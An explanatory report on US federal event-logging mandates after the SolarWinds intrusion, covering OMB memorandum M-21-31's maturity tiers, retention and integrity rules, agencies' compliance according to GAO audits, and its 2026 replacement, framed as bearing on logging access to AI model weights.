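# US federal event-logging mandates after SolarWinds, and whether a similar rule would work for access to AI model weights

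## What the SolarWinds intrusion showed about missing logs

Event logging is the automatic recording of what happens on a computer system. Each event log is a time-stamped record of one event, such as a login or the reading of a file. Security staff use these records to notice intruders and to work out afterwards what the intruders did. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind federal agencies, sets the logging rules for federal civilian systems. In August 2021, eight months after the discovery of an intrusion through software made by the Texas company SolarWinds, OMB issued a memorandum with the number M-21-31 and the title *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021). The memorandum specified what agencies had to record, how long they had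 to keep it and whom they had to show it to. On 22 May 2026, OMB rescinded it and replaced it with memorandum M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026).

The federal experience bears on the newer question of whether a similar rule would work for access to the model weights of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A theft could easily go unnoticed because copying leaves the original files in place and the developer's model keeps working. Unless some system recorded the reading or transfer of the weights, there may be no evidence of the theft.

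### From the machine to the analyst

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023) describes an audit log as a chronological record of system activity, made up of individual entries. The entry below is invented, but its fields come from the list of minimum fields in M-21-31.

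| Field | Value | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 2020-06-11T02:14:07.482Z | The event happened at 2:14 a.m. on 11 June in Coordinated Universal Time (the "Z"), which was 10:14 p.m. on 10 June in Washington |
| Event type | FILE_COPY | An account copied a file |
| Status code | 0 | The system allowed it |
| Device identifier | 00-00-5E-00-53-1F | The hardware address of the machine involved |
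| Session ID | 7c41e2 | Other entries with this value belong to the same login |
| Source IP | 192.0.2.44 | The network address that sent the request |
| Destination IP | 198.51.100.10 | The server that held the file |
| User ID | j.rivera | The account that made the request |
| Command | copy budget_draft.docx | The instruction the account gave |

The entry shows that the account j.rivera copied a budget draft, but an intruder with Rivera's password would have left the same entry. To tell the two apart, an analyst needs other entries that show whether Rivera usually works at ten in the evening and from that address, and what else happened in session 7c41e2. Comparing entries from different servers requires their clocks to agree. If the file server's clock runs four minutes behind the login server's, the copying may appear to come before the login.

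The machine first writes the entry to its own disk. An entry stored only there is of limited use, because an intruder who controls the machine may be able to delete it and nobody is likely to be reading it. M-21-31 required agencies to forward logs automatically, encrypted and in near real time, to central storage and to security information and event management (SIEM) software, which gathers logs from many sources and searches them for signs of attack. If the software finds, for example, one account logging in from two distant cities within ten minutes, it can alert the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Large departments often have a SOC in each component and another at the top.

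This chain can break if nobody turned on the right kind of logging, if forwarding stops and no one notices, or if the entry reaches the SIEM but matches none of its rules. Young addressed the second failure by requiring an alert whenever logging stopped unexpectedly.

### The intrusion

Many federal agencies used SolarWinds' Orion software to monitor activity on their networks and manage the devices attached to them. Such software needs wide administrative privileges, so whoever controls it has broad access to the network from the start. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) attributes the intrusion to the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service, as the federal government later confirmed.

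Kevin Mandia, chief executive of the security company FireEye, explained the method to Congress in February 2021 (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *Weathering the Storm*, 2021). The attackers broke into SolarWinds and tampered with its build process, the step that turns source code into a finished product, without changing the source code itself. In October 2019 they inserted harmless code to test whether it would reach customers. It did, and by March 2020 they had replaced it with an implant that gave them hidden access to any network that installed the next Orion update. Nearly 18,000 customers downloaded that update.

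Most of those customers probably lost nothing. The attackers chose about 100 organisations and worked on them by hand. They first stole credentials, then reached information, in Mandia's words, "the same way people and employees do". They went after particular documents and emails, and took source code or software from some victims. Carolyn Maloney, who chaired the hearing, counted at least nine federal agencies among the victims, including the Departments of Justice, State, Treasury and Homeland Security. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal civilian networks, is part of Homeland Security.

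How long the attackers went unnoticed depends on whether one counts from the breach of SolarWinds or from the later compromises of agencies and companies. The summary of CISA's alert reposted in MWUA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020) dated those later compromises to at least March 2020, about nine months before the discovery. Bennie Thompson, chairman of the House homeland security committee, put the period at nearly a year. The attackers were inside SolarWinds for longer, but official dates for this differ. GAO in 2022 gave January 2019 as the earliest date, citing the company's chief executive, while a footnote in GAO's 2023 report says the campaign began in September 2019.

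FireEye found the intrusion because it was itself a victim. Its staff noticed unusual activity on the company's network and repeatedly traced the earliest signs of compromise to a SolarWinds server, where the trail stopped. To find out what was wrong with the server, FireEye had to take apart the Orion software, which contained over 18,000 files. Of these, 3,500 were executable programs that decompiled into a million lines of code. Nearly 100 people worked on the case, most of them veterans of computer forensics. Few agencies could have done the same. Even FireEye took several months to spot the attackers. Mandia told the Senate that they might be active for three hours one day and then stay away for a week, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network*.

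Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told senators that "you can only secure what you can see" and that federal protection had relied largely on sensors at the network perimeter for a decade, CyberScoop reported. Such sensors were unlikely to flag a signed update from a regular supplier. Once the attackers were inside and using stolen credentials, the evidence was in records of logins, mailboxes and files on the agencies' own systems and in the cloud.

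### What the investigators could not find out

Those records were uneven. GAO reported in 2022 that one lesson agencies drew was that differing levels of data preservation had limited the collection of evidence. GAO did not specify in its summary which agencies had lost which records. But an agency that kept logs for 90 days and learned of the intrusion in December 2020 could look back only to September, about six months after the first tainted updates went out. Its records of the attackers' first logins would already have been gone.

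Some records had never existed. At the House hearing, Representative James Langevin cited a CISA alert on Microsoft's cloud services. The alert said that cloud systems often produce much less security log data than systems on an organisation's own premises, and that customers needed a more expensive Office 365 licence to detect certain compromised accounts. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, answered that the company recommended that licence to everyone but some customers did not want to buy it. Mandia was more hopeful about the cloud because data is easier to monitor in one place than spread over many. Both points seem right to me, since a cloud provider may see a great deal while its customers see only what it records and sells to them.

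Langevin's complaint and Mandia's optimism are compatible, in other words, but only for customers who get to see the provider's records.

The hearing also produced two very different measures of the damage to email. Microsoft knew of 60 organisations where the attackers had opened at least one cloud mailbox, and its staff had put the confirmed total at about 77 accounts, which Smith thought was in the right range. Representative Eleanor Holmes Norton, however, spoke of up to 3 percent of the mailboxes at the Department of Justice alone, or roughly 3,500. It may well be that Microsoft's figure covers confirmed access, while Norton's covers possible access. Investigators need good mailbox logs to confirm that the attackers opened a possibly affected account, or to clear it.

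Other evidence existed but was scattered. GAO found that agencies shared information slowly and with difficulty. Thompson complained that clauses in agencies' contracts prevented suppliers from telling CISA about malicious activity on an agency's network. The public testimony contains little evidence that the attackers interfered with the logs. James Comer, the senior Republican on the oversight committee, said in his opening statement that the attackers had covered their steps, but he gave no example of a deleted or altered log.

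Missing logs did not cause every gap. In February 2021 SolarWinds still did not know how the attackers had first got in, even though its investigators were sifting several terabytes of data. Its chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, had narrowed 15 lines of inquiry to three (guessed passwords, stolen credentials or a flaw in another company's software). Logs also cannot show what a foreign intelligence service does with the emails it has read, which was one reason Mandia doubted that anyone would ever know the full damage. Smith added that many of the hacked customers could have protected themselves better with well-known security practices. Better logs would probably not have kept the implant out, but they might have exposed the attackers sooner, and each agency would have known more about what it had lost.

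### Section 8, and who may give orders to whom

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021. Section 8 (Federal Register, 2021) covers logs, mostly by assigning tasks to other officials. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 14 days to recommend to OMB which logs agencies should keep, how long to keep them, how soon to start and how to protect them. OMB then had 90 days to turn the recommendations into policy. If the recommendations arrived on the last permitted day, OMB's deadline was 24 August. OMB issued the policy, memorandum M-21-31, on 27 August.

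The order set some of the OMB policy's requirements in advance, and these match the problems of the previous winter fairly closely. It called for cryptographic protection of logs to guard against tampering, and for periodic checks against their hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters it. To address scattered records, it required the policy to give each agency's highest-level SOC centralised access to logs. Agencies also had to give logs to CISA and the FBI on request, within the limits of the law. The order left retention periods and the ranking of logs by importance to OMB. It also required OMB to work with agency heads to ensure adequate resources, but provided no money.

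OMB can give such orders because the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires agencies to comply with its policies, as GAO explains. The Act also requires them to comply with the Department of Homeland Security's binding operational directives, which CISA issues. CISA also advises agencies and sends teams to help after an intrusion. Under a law passed shortly before the hearing, it may hunt for intruders on an agency's networks without the agency's consent. The FBI uses the logs it requests in its investigations. Inspectors general, the independent auditors attached to individual agencies, rate the agencies' security programmes and report on failures. Homeland Security's inspector general found that CISA had lacked the resources to respond well to SolarWinds, including a secure communications system and enough staff, according to Defense Daily's *SolarWinds Breach Revealed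 Shortcomings At CISA, DHS IG Report Shows*. GAO audits the whole government but can only make recommendations.

All these powers apply only within the federal government. OMB addressed both memoranda to the heads of executive departments and agencies, and neither binds private firms. They may still affect a company that runs a system on an agency's behalf, since Vought makes the agency responsible for logging there too, but the duty covers only that system. Both memoranda exempt national security systems, which include many military and intelligence networks. Section 9 of the executive order gave the Defense Department 60 days to adopt requirements for those systems at least as strict as the civilian ones, with exceptions allowed where a mission required them.

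M-26-14 therefore does not cover a frontier developer that keeps its weights on its own servers for its own business, and neither did M-21-31. To require such a developer to log access to its weights, the government would need a statute, a contract or some other authority beyond OMB's memoranda.

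## What M-21-31 told agencies to record, keep and share

OMB built M-21-31 around a maturity model that graded how far each agency had got with event logging, on four tiers from EL0 to EL3. The grade applied to the whole agency rather than to individual systems. An agency reached a tier only when all its components met that tier's requirements, so one bureau with poor records could hold a department at EL0. Young told agencies to start with their high-impact systems and high value assets, where a breach would do the most harm, but finishing those alone did not raise an agency's grade.

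### The timetable and the tiers

Each agency first had 60 days, until 26 October 2021, to assess its logging against the maturity model, work out what money and effort it still needed, and send OMB its plans and estimates. It then had to reach EL1 by 27 August 2022, EL2 by 27 February 2023 and EL3 by 27 August 2023. OMB told CISA to send teams to advise on the self-assessments and, with the FBI, to publish tools to help with them. The memorandum set no penalty for missing a deadline, and at the final one only three of the 23 agencies that GAO reviewed were at EL3.

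The tiers refer to the Domain Name System (DNS) and to containers. DNS turns names such as example.gov into network addresses, so a record of DNS queries shows which sites a machine tried to reach. Containers are self-contained packages of software that run side by side on shared machines.

| Tier and rating | Deadline | What the agency had to add |
|---|---|---|
| EL0, not effective | None | Nothing. The agency or one of its components did not yet keep all criticality level 0 logs properly |
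| EL1, basic | 27 August 2022 | Level 0 logs, minimum fields, a common time standard, forwarding to central systems, protection against tampering, DNS logging, access for CISA and the FBI, central collection within each component, and plans for automated response and for monitoring user behaviour |
| EL2, intermediate | 27 February 2023 | Level 1 and 2 logs, published log formats for the agency's own software, readable storage of the data it collected from encrypted traffic, and access for the top-level SOC to levels 0 and 1 |
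| EL3, advanced | 27 August 2023 | Level 3 logs, working automated response and user behaviour monitoring, container monitoring, and access for the top-level SOC to every level |

M-21-31 spread the required logs unevenly across its three deadlines. Its technical appendix lists them in 58 rows. The 22 rows at level 0 were due at EL1, the 32 at levels 1 and 2 were due only six months later at EL2, and the remaining four were due at EL3. Row counts are a crude measure, since one row covers little more than the addresses a network assigns and another covers nearly everything a Windows machine records. Still, agencies had half as long for the 32 rows at EL2 as for the 22 at EL1, and the EL2 logs were due just after agencies had built the central systems to receive them.

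The definitions of the two lowest tiers also left a gap between them. An agency was at EL0 if it failed to keep its level 0 logs properly, but to reach EL1 it had to keep those logs and meet nine other requirements. An agency that kept every level 0 log properly but ran its clocks wrongly fitted neither definition. It presumably counted as EL0, in which case an agency that met nine of the ten requirements got the same grade as one that had barely started.

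### How OMB ranked the logs

M-21-31 assigned each type of log a criticality level from 0 to 3 based on how useful it was for detecting threats, with 0 the most useful. The level did not depend on the importance of the system that produced the log, so login records from a staff canteen's website and a tax database were both at level 0.

Identity records were at level 0. They covered account creation and deletion, password and role changes, and each use of a credential. The SolarWinds attackers had worked largely with stolen credentials, so an investigator of a similar intrusion would probably want these records first. Operating system logs were also at level 0, including records of opening files, starting programs and clearing the audit log itself.

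According to the memorandum, nearly all successful attacks on cloud services result from mistakes in the customer's own configuration. The level 0 list for the cloud therefore concentrates on changes to settings, such as those for privileged roles, encryption key management, logging policies and the rules that trigger alerts. It also includes access to stored files and any activity on "breakglass" accounts, which are for emergencies and should normally be unused.

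Level 1 included endpoint detection and response, software that watches individual laptops and servers for signs of attack. It also included users' database queries, which OMB wanted so that investigators could replay them and see what an intruder had taken or inserted. Level 2 included most application logs and data loss prevention, software that looks for sensitive files leaving the network. Level 3 included mainframe logs, changes to spam dictionaries, and container cluster events, which are records from groups of machines that run containers together.

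Some types of log appeared at more than one level. Data loss prevention (DLP) had its own row at level 2, with a detailed list of contents, but the level 0 rows for general network and cloud logging also included "DLP logs". Firewall and VPN logs appeared at both level 0 and level 1. An agency could read this as a demand for basic logs first and fuller ones later, though that explanation is not in the memorandum. An agency that followed the level 0 rows as written had to collect its DLP logs six months earlier than one that followed the level 2 row.

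OMB also put software update logs at level 3, even though the memorandum cites SolarWinds in its first sentence and the attackers in that case came in through an update. But a log of updates would have shown only that a customer had installed a properly signed version of Orion, and the operating system logs at level 0 already included records of software installation.

### What each entry had to contain

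M-21-31 required every log to include a minimum set of fields, where applicable. These included the time, status, device, session and addresses shown in the invented j.rivera entry. They also included the number of the larger network that an address belongs to, the response time and any additional headers, such as those sent with a web request.

Agencies had to include the username and the command only "where appropriate". Where possible, they also had to write each entry as label-value pairs (such as user=j.rivera), which software can split reliably, and give each type of event a unique identifier.

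This list fits network traffic better than it fits files. It has no field for the name of the file or other object someone opened. An investigator had to get that name from the command, if the log held one, or from the separate contents the appendix prescribed for each category. The row on cloud storage listed the file and its hash, so a drafter who copied only the minimum fields would lose both.

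Timestamps had to be precise to the millisecond and follow two standards, ISO 8601 and RFC 3339, which put the year first and end with the offset from Coordinated Universal Time. Agencies had to set their clocks by a GPS master station clock or, failing that, by the authenticated time service of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They could use public time servers, which are neither authenticated nor encrypted, only as a temporary last resort.

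If software produced a different format, the agency had to convert the entries before storing them. Conversion cannot add precision missing from the original entries. *CloudTrail log file entries for Amazon S3 and S3 on Outposts*, a technical guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), shows sample records with times only to the second, such as 2019-02-01T03:18:19Z. An agency could add three zeros to satisfy the format, but it could not tell which of two events within that second came first. The order of the entries would not help, because AWS warns that its log files list events in no specific order.

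### Thirty months at every tier

Agencies had to keep nearly every category of log for 12 months in active storage and then 18 months in cold storage, 30 months in total. All the periods were minimums. OMB defined active storage as frequently used and easy to access, and cold storage as low-cost with "some level of access and use". It set no time limit for retrieving logs from cold storage.

M-21-31 made two clear exceptions to its usual retention periods. Agencies had to keep full packet captures, which are copies of the actual data crossing a network, for only 72 hours. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), which decides when agencies may destroy records, found that reasonable in *GRS 3.2 Information Systems Security Records* (2022) because the captures are large and soon stop being useful. Agencies also had to keep logs from Google's cloud service in active storage for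 six months instead of 12, then in cold storage for the usual 18. NARA's appraiser found nothing in the memorandum to explain the difference.

In the row for container cluster events, the memorandum repeats the category name where the retention period should be, apparently by mistake. NARA read the rule as 30 months for every event log outside Google's cloud, which is probably what OMB meant.

A minimum retention period does not by itself allow an agency to delete records when it ends. NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 3.2, Information Systems Security Records* explains that only a NARA-approved schedule gives that authority. According to Nextgov's *NARA to Publish First Update to Cybersecurity Records Rules Since 2014* (2023), NARA released a draft in January 2022, and the final version, NARA's *Transmittal No. 33 General Records Schedule 3.2*, was due a year later. The final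 version was therefore due about 17 months after the memorandum. The delay mattered little for ordinary event logs, because even those created on the day of the memorandum did not reach their 30-month minimum until February 2024. But packet captures reached their minimum age after three days, and an agency without a suitable schedule of its own had no clear authority to delete them.

NARA's schedule also removed most of the benefit of the Google exception. To keep its list short, NARA gave all event logs a single retention period of 30 months. An agency that wanted to discard its Google logs after 24 months had to apply for a separate schedule.

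M-21-31 set retention periods by log category, not by tier, so an agency at EL1 had to keep its level 0 logs for the same 30 months as an agency at EL3. Higher tiers added more categories. AWS's *What US federal customers need to know about memorandum M-21-31* correctly applies the full 30 months at EL1.

Several other guides misstate these requirements. PolicyRisk's *OMB Memo M-21-31* gives 30 days of retention for EL1 and 90 days of active storage for EL2. Christian's *Improving Federal Cybersecurity Through the OMB M-21-31 Event Log Management Maturity Model*, an article for the network-monitoring company Netscout, presents the 30-month retention period as a feature of EL3. It also places the checks against tampering at EL2, although they were part of EL1. These errors matter because an agency that kept its logs for 30 days would have discarded its record of the first SolarWinds compromises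 about eight months before anyone discovered the intrusion.

The timetable made retention hard to assess. An agency that first switched on a log source in August 2021 could not have 30 months of its entries by any of the three deadlines. An assessor in August 2023 could only check that the agency had set its storage to keep them that long, and M-21-31 did not explain how to grade such an agency.

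### Who inside the agency could see the logs

OMB gave central teams access to the logs in stages. At EL1, each component had to collect its own logs in an "Enterprise Log Manager", and its SOC had to watch for interruptions in the flow of logs. The department's top-level SOC might still not be able to see any of those logs at this stage.

At EL2, the top-level SOC had to be able to see every log at criticality levels 0 and 1 and set up searches across components. If an intruder tries one stolen password in four bureaus, each bureau's SOC may see a single failed login and ignore it, but a team with all four records can see the pattern. Logs at level 2 could stay with the component until EL3, when the top-level SOC had to have access to everything.

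The top-level access that Executive Order 14028 had called for did not begin until 18 months after the memorandum, presumably because a department cannot centralise logs that its bureaus are not yet collecting. As a result, the teams best placed to spot an intrusion across several bureaus were the last to get the logs.

The higher tiers also required agencies to make more use of their logs. At EL1, agencies only had to plan for automated response and user behaviour analytics. At EL3, both had to be running. In automated response, software follows a prepared "playbook" when it detects a given type of incident. In user behaviour analytics, software models an account's normal activity and flags departures from it. This monitoring had to cover accounts belonging to programs as well as people, and raise alerts about threats including stolen credentials, improper access to assets, and an attacker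 moving from one machine to another.

### Access for CISA and the FBI

From EL1, agencies had to give logs and other relevant data to CISA and the FBI on request. OMB set no fixed deadline, so CISA or the FBI specified the timeline, which could mean near real-time access. PolicyRisk gives deadlines of 48 hours for ordinary requests and 12 hours for urgent ones, but these figures do not appear in the memorandum, and another passage on the same PolicyRisk page gives 72 hours.

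CISA's access had firmer legal support than the FBI's. Section 3553(l) of Title 44 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added at the start of 2021, lets the Secretary of Homeland Security obtain and use agency information to protect systems from cybersecurity risks, and lets agency heads disclose it to the Secretary, regardless of any other law. The provision does not mention the FBI. M-21-31 made this sharing mandatory and extended it to the FBI, but only "to the extent consistent with applicable law". On this reading, a privacy statute that could not stop a disclosure to CISA might still limit what agencies could give the FBI.

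CISA also received some material without asking for it:

- At EL1, agencies had to give it a list, daily or through an automatic feed, of the site names that their staff often looked up but that did not appear on general lists of popular sites. This would presumably help CISA tell unusual but legitimate traffic from an attacker's.
- At EL2, they had to send it the log formats of software that they or their contractors had developed, with any update due within one business day. They also had to publish the formats on the government's open data site.
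- At EL3, they had to send it updates to their automated response playbooks, again within one business day.

One EL2 requirement, titled "Inspection of Encrypted Data", left agencies to decide whether to decrypt all the traffic on their networks. FedRAMP (2023), the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use, pointed out that OMB policy neither required nor prohibited such decryption. Agencies had to weigh what they would learn against the risk of having devices that can read all of an organisation's traffic. An agency that inspected its traffic in full had to log more fields. Otherwise it logged the metadata it had, such as who connected to what and when.

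### Protecting the logs

An intruder with administrator rights can try to delete logs, alter them or stop the system from producing them. The integrity rules in M-21-31, all of which applied from EL1, addressed all three.

Agencies also had to protect logs from deletion by promptly copying current log files to an authorised backup, such as a central log server or write-once media, where data cannot be changed once recorded. This added to the protection that forwarding already gave.

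Against alteration, they had to check log files against their hashes periodically and whenever someone opened them, throughout the retention period.

The memorandum did not resolve some limits of hashing. A hash cannot reveal changes made before it was computed, so files still in use depended on access controls and separation from other systems for protection. OMB also did not say where to keep the hashes. An intruder who can edit both a log and its stored hash can make them match again, so a similar rule should require logs and hashes to be stored separately.

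Agencies had to confirm that logging was switched on and place "traps" on the data streams to detect interruptions. If logging stopped unexpectedly, the people responsible for monitoring had to receive an alert in near real time and investigate promptly. Agencies also had to watch for unexpected changes to credentials, privileges and configuration across the organisation.

Finally, agencies had to let only people whose jobs required it view or change logs, document each use of the logs, and regularly review those records. Logs can contain sensitive data. For web applications, level 1 included the full contents of requests and responses, which might include whatever a member of the public had typed into a benefits form. OMB told agencies to encrypt that data and look for signs of improper use.

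### An administrator copies a file from cloud storage

In a hypothetical case, Dana Lee, an administrator in one bureau of a large department, copies a sensitive file from Amazon's S3 storage service to a laptop on 10 October 2022. The department was responsible for logging this. After consulting OMB, FedRAMP concluded that M-21-31 did not apply directly to commercial cloud services, but that authorised services had to support the agencies that used them.

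In *OMB M-21-31 Logging Compliance*, Cloud.gov, a hosting service run by the General Services Administration, offers agencies EL1 compliance "out-of-the-box". But agencies still have to set up any forwarding to their own SIEM, and EL1 required forwarding to a SIEM.

The table lists the main records Lee's department had to have and which SOCs had to be able to see them. "Both" means the bureau's SOC and the department's.

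| Record | Level | Minimum retention | EL1 | EL2 | EL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee's login and use of administrator privileges | 0 | 30 months | Bureau | Both | Both |
| The request for the file in cloud storage | 0 | 30 months | Bureau | Both | Both |
| The network connection that carried it | 0 | 30 months | Bureau | Both | Both |
| A transfer from the laptop to a USB drive | 0 | 30 months | Bureau | Both | Both |
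| Endpoint detection record from the laptop | 1 | 30 months | No duty yet | Both | Both |
| Detailed data loss prevention record | 2 | 30 months | No duty yet | Bureau | Both |
| Full packet capture, if the bureau inspected its traffic | 2 | 72 hours | No duty yet | Bureau | Both |
| Container cluster events, if Lee worked from a container | 3 | None printed, probably 30 months | No duty yet | No duty yet | Both |

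The 30-month records had to stay in active storage until 10 October 2023 and in cold storage until 10 April 2025. Vought rescinded M-21-31 about a year after the retention period for this event had ended. The agency could have deleted any packet capture by 13 October 2022, quite possibly before anyone had a reason to look for it.

The second row of the table is the easiest to get wrong. M-21-31 told agencies that used AWS to keep the logs of CloudTrail, the service that records activity in an AWS account. But CloudTrail records the reading of individual files only if the customer turns on "data events", which are off by default and cost extra, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. AWS's *WKLD.07* advises customers to turn them on for storage that holds sensitive data. A department that used CloudTrail with its default settings would have had no CloudTrail entry for Lee's copy.

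The memorandum also listed S3 access logs, a separate record of requests for stored files, and its general cloud row asked for file access logs. A department that followed the whole text would therefore have had evidence of those requests. OMB was more explicit about Google's cloud, where it told agencies to enable the recording of data reads and writes. The same instruction for AWS would have removed any doubt about whether agencies had to record them there too.

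The general cloud row had a related gap for encryption keys. It covered changes to key management, so the department had to record it if Lee altered a key or the rules for using one. It did not mention using an existing key to decrypt a file, so if Lee already had permission to use the key, no entry under that row would show the decryption.

Lee might also have tried to switch off the logging first. That change to the logging policy was a level 0 event, and the interruption should have alerted the bureau's SOC. If Lee later read the log, the department's records of who had read its logs should have shown that too.

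It is less certain that anyone would have noticed an ordinary copy made with the logging left on. From EL1 onward, the entries had to reach the SIEM in near real time, but M-21-31 did not require the SIEM to have a rule to flag an administrator downloading an unusual file. Alerts for improper access became compulsory only with the behaviour monitoring at EL3. At EL1 or EL2, the department could have met every requirement and kept a full record of the copy for 30 months without anyone looking at it.

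## How many agencies complied, and what it cost

M-21-31 required every agency to reach EL3 by 27 August 2023, its final deadline. GAO assessed 23 agencies and found three at EL3, none at EL2, three at EL1 and 17 still at EL0. Those 17 should have reached EL1 by August 2022.

The count was part of a wider audit of how well agencies could respond to cyber incidents, which Senator Gary Peters requested as chairman of the Senate homeland security committee. The audit ran from January 2022 to December 2023 and covered the 24 agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990, including all the large departments. GAO left the Defense Department out of the logging count because M-21-31 did not apply to it. The audit did not cover the dozens of smaller civilian agencies.

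To judge progress on logging, the auditors interviewed officials and read documents such as agencies' gap analyses and implementation plans. In describing their method, they don't mention testing the logs themselves, for example by asking for one server's login records from eleven months earlier. The tiers are therefore based largely on what agencies and OMB reported, and actual progress may have been somewhat worse.

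| Tier in August 2023 | Number | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| EL3 | 3 | Agriculture, National Science Foundation, Small Business Administration |
| EL2 | 0 | None |
| EL1 | 3 | General Services Administration, Social Security Administration, Agency for International Development (USAID) |
| EL0 | 17 | Commerce, Education, Energy, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, Interior, Justice, Labor, State, Transportation, Treasury, Veterans Affairs, Environmental Protection Agency, NASA, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Office of Personnel Management |

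CISA and the FBI could demand logs from every other agency, but neither of their parent departments, Homeland Security and Justice, had met the requirements for its own most important logs.

GAO did not explain why no agency was at EL2. Perhaps most of the difficulty was in reaching EL1, which required central systems and applied to every component at once. An agency that had built those systems and could collect the many logs required at EL2 had few more to add for EL3. But only six agencies were above EL0, so EL2 could also have been empty by chance.

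Inspectors general had rated the same agencies more favourably. They score information security programmes from 1 to 5, with 4 or above counting as effective. In GAO's compilation of the fiscal year 2022 ratings, all 23 agencies scored at least 3 for the function that includes incident response, and the Justice Department scored 5. All six agencies that were above EL0 in August 2023 had scored 4 or 5, but so had nine of the 17 at EL0. These ratings mostly concern processes, such as procedures for handling an incident, so a high score is weak evidence that an agency has the logs it would need to investigate one.

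### Why three agencies finished

Officials at two of the three successful agencies credited work that had begun before M-21-31. The Small Business Administration had already started to streamline its cybersecurity services across the agency, as federal guidance on logging recommends. The Department of Agriculture had been consolidating its security operations centers to comply with an OMB memorandum from fiscal year 2018, and its official said this had also helped with the logging rules. The third agency, the National Science Foundation, had worked closely with its SIEM supplier and obtained enhanced licensing.

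Agriculture is the most useful of these cases for anyone drafting a similar rule. It is a large department with many bureaus, so small size does not explain its success. M-21-31 left access for a department's top-level SOC to the later tiers, but Agriculture had been merging its SOCs for several years before it had to collect the new logs. It therefore presumably had fewer separate teams and tools to coordinate.

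Still, these are officials' own explanations, given afterwards. The 2018 memorandum presumably applied to other departments, and GAO did not report whether any of them consolidated their SOCs and still ended up at EL0. The foundation's explanation suggests that money could buy part of the solution, but the audit does not give the licence's price.

### Ninety-eight percent complete and still at EL0

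One official told GAO that his agency was graded EL0 even though it had completed 98 percent of the requirements for EL1. Other officials complained that the scoring was "all or nothing" because a few unfinished systems could keep an agency from getting credit for its work on all the others.

A rule that requires every system to meet EL1 is hardest for agencies with many systems. If each system independently had a 98 percent chance of meeting EL1 by the deadline, an agency with 10 systems would have an 82 percent chance of reaching EL1 (0.98 to the tenth power). The chance would fall to 36 percent with 50 systems and below 2 percent with 200. Real systems are not independent, because one central tool can bring many of them into compliance together, but each additional system could still cause the agency to miss EL1.

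Congress also couldn't tell from the grade which of the 17 agencies at EL0 had nearly finished. Agencies got no credit for sensible choices either. If the last 2 percent was an old system due for retirement, an agency could spend heavily on logging for it, or move on to more useful work and stay at EL0.

There is still a case for the strict rule, because an intruder may need only one system without logs, and a score of 98 percent can hide the fact that the missing 2 percent holds the most sensitive data. But an EL0 rating does not reveal that either. An overseer would learn more from a list of the systems that still lack logging, with the sensitivity of each. Under M-26-14, agencies report the percentage of their systems at each maturity level, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026).

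### From the audit to May 2026

Few agencies expected to catch up quickly. Of the 20 that had missed EL3, two told GAO that they would reach EL1 in fiscal year 2023, and another said it would do so by fiscal year 2024. Seven expected to reach EL3 between fiscal years 2024 and 2026. Ten gave no updated date.

Several agencies gave more specifics in their formal comments on the audit. USAID's entry comes from its reply to its own inspector general, who had raised the same problem in September 2023.

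| Agency | Tier, August 2023 | Date or plan | Difficulty mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAID | EL1 | Full implementation by 31 December 2023 | None |
| Environmental Protection Agency | EL0 | All requirements by 15 August 2024 | None |
| Labor | EL0 | All requirements by 30 September 2024 | None |
| Energy | EL0 | Compliance by 2028 | Only "where technically feasible" |
| Education | EL0 | Work through the tiers in order of risk | Funding, bandwidth, and the amount and type of storage |
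| Health and Human Services | EL0 | Balance further steps against their projected cost | Wanted updated guidance on which logs CISA considered critical |
| Housing and Urban Development | EL0 | Had bought a new SIEM and a platform for analysing user behaviour | None |
| NASA | EL0 | Write a comprehensive plan | Uniquely designed systems, limited resources |
| Office of Personnel Management | EL0 | Prioritise projects | Limited resources, including funding |

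Energy's date was five years after the EL3 deadline. OMB rescinded the memorandum well before it arrived.

GAO recommended that 19 agencies fully implement the logging requirements. These were all the agencies below EL3 except USAID, whose inspector general had already made the same recommendation. In May 2026, almost two and a half years later, GAO still listed all 19 recommendations as open, including those for Labor and the Environmental Protection Agency, whose own target dates had passed more than 18 months earlier. GAO had closed only one recommendation from the audit, which was for CISA to add detail to a set of written procedures.

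GAO said that each of the 19 agencies "had not provided sufficient evidence" to close the recommendation. This finding does not show which tier an agency had reached. An agency could have moved from EL0 to EL2 in the meantime, or even finished the work without proving it to the auditors. GAO now plans to report on what agencies have done under M-26-14, so there may never be a final count against the old tiers.

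At the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs human resources for the federal workforce, the Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) examined 55 systems that should have met at least EL1 and found that 19 did not. The fieldwork ended in August 2025, three years after the deadline for that tier. About 65 percent of the systems passed, but under M-21-31 OPM as a whole was still at EL0.

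OPM disputed the criticism. It was already sending logs from its financial systems and high value assets to its SIEM, and it planned to add the remaining systems by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year. Its leadership had approved this phased plan, and OPM considered it consistent with CISA's supplementary guidance. The plan also matched Young's advice to start with the most important systems. The OPM Office of the Inspector General answered that if OPM planned to finish later, it had not yet finished. Both were right, because an agency could follow Young's advice without raising its grade.

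OPM also objected that the auditors were penalising it twice, once for not feeding logs into the SIEM and once for not meeting EL1. The inspector general replied that the findings covered different things, because EL1 also included a common time standard and the logging of DNS queries. The findings did overlap, since forwarding logs was part of EL1 too, but OPM could have sent all its logs to the SIEM with inconsistent timestamps and still not met EL1.

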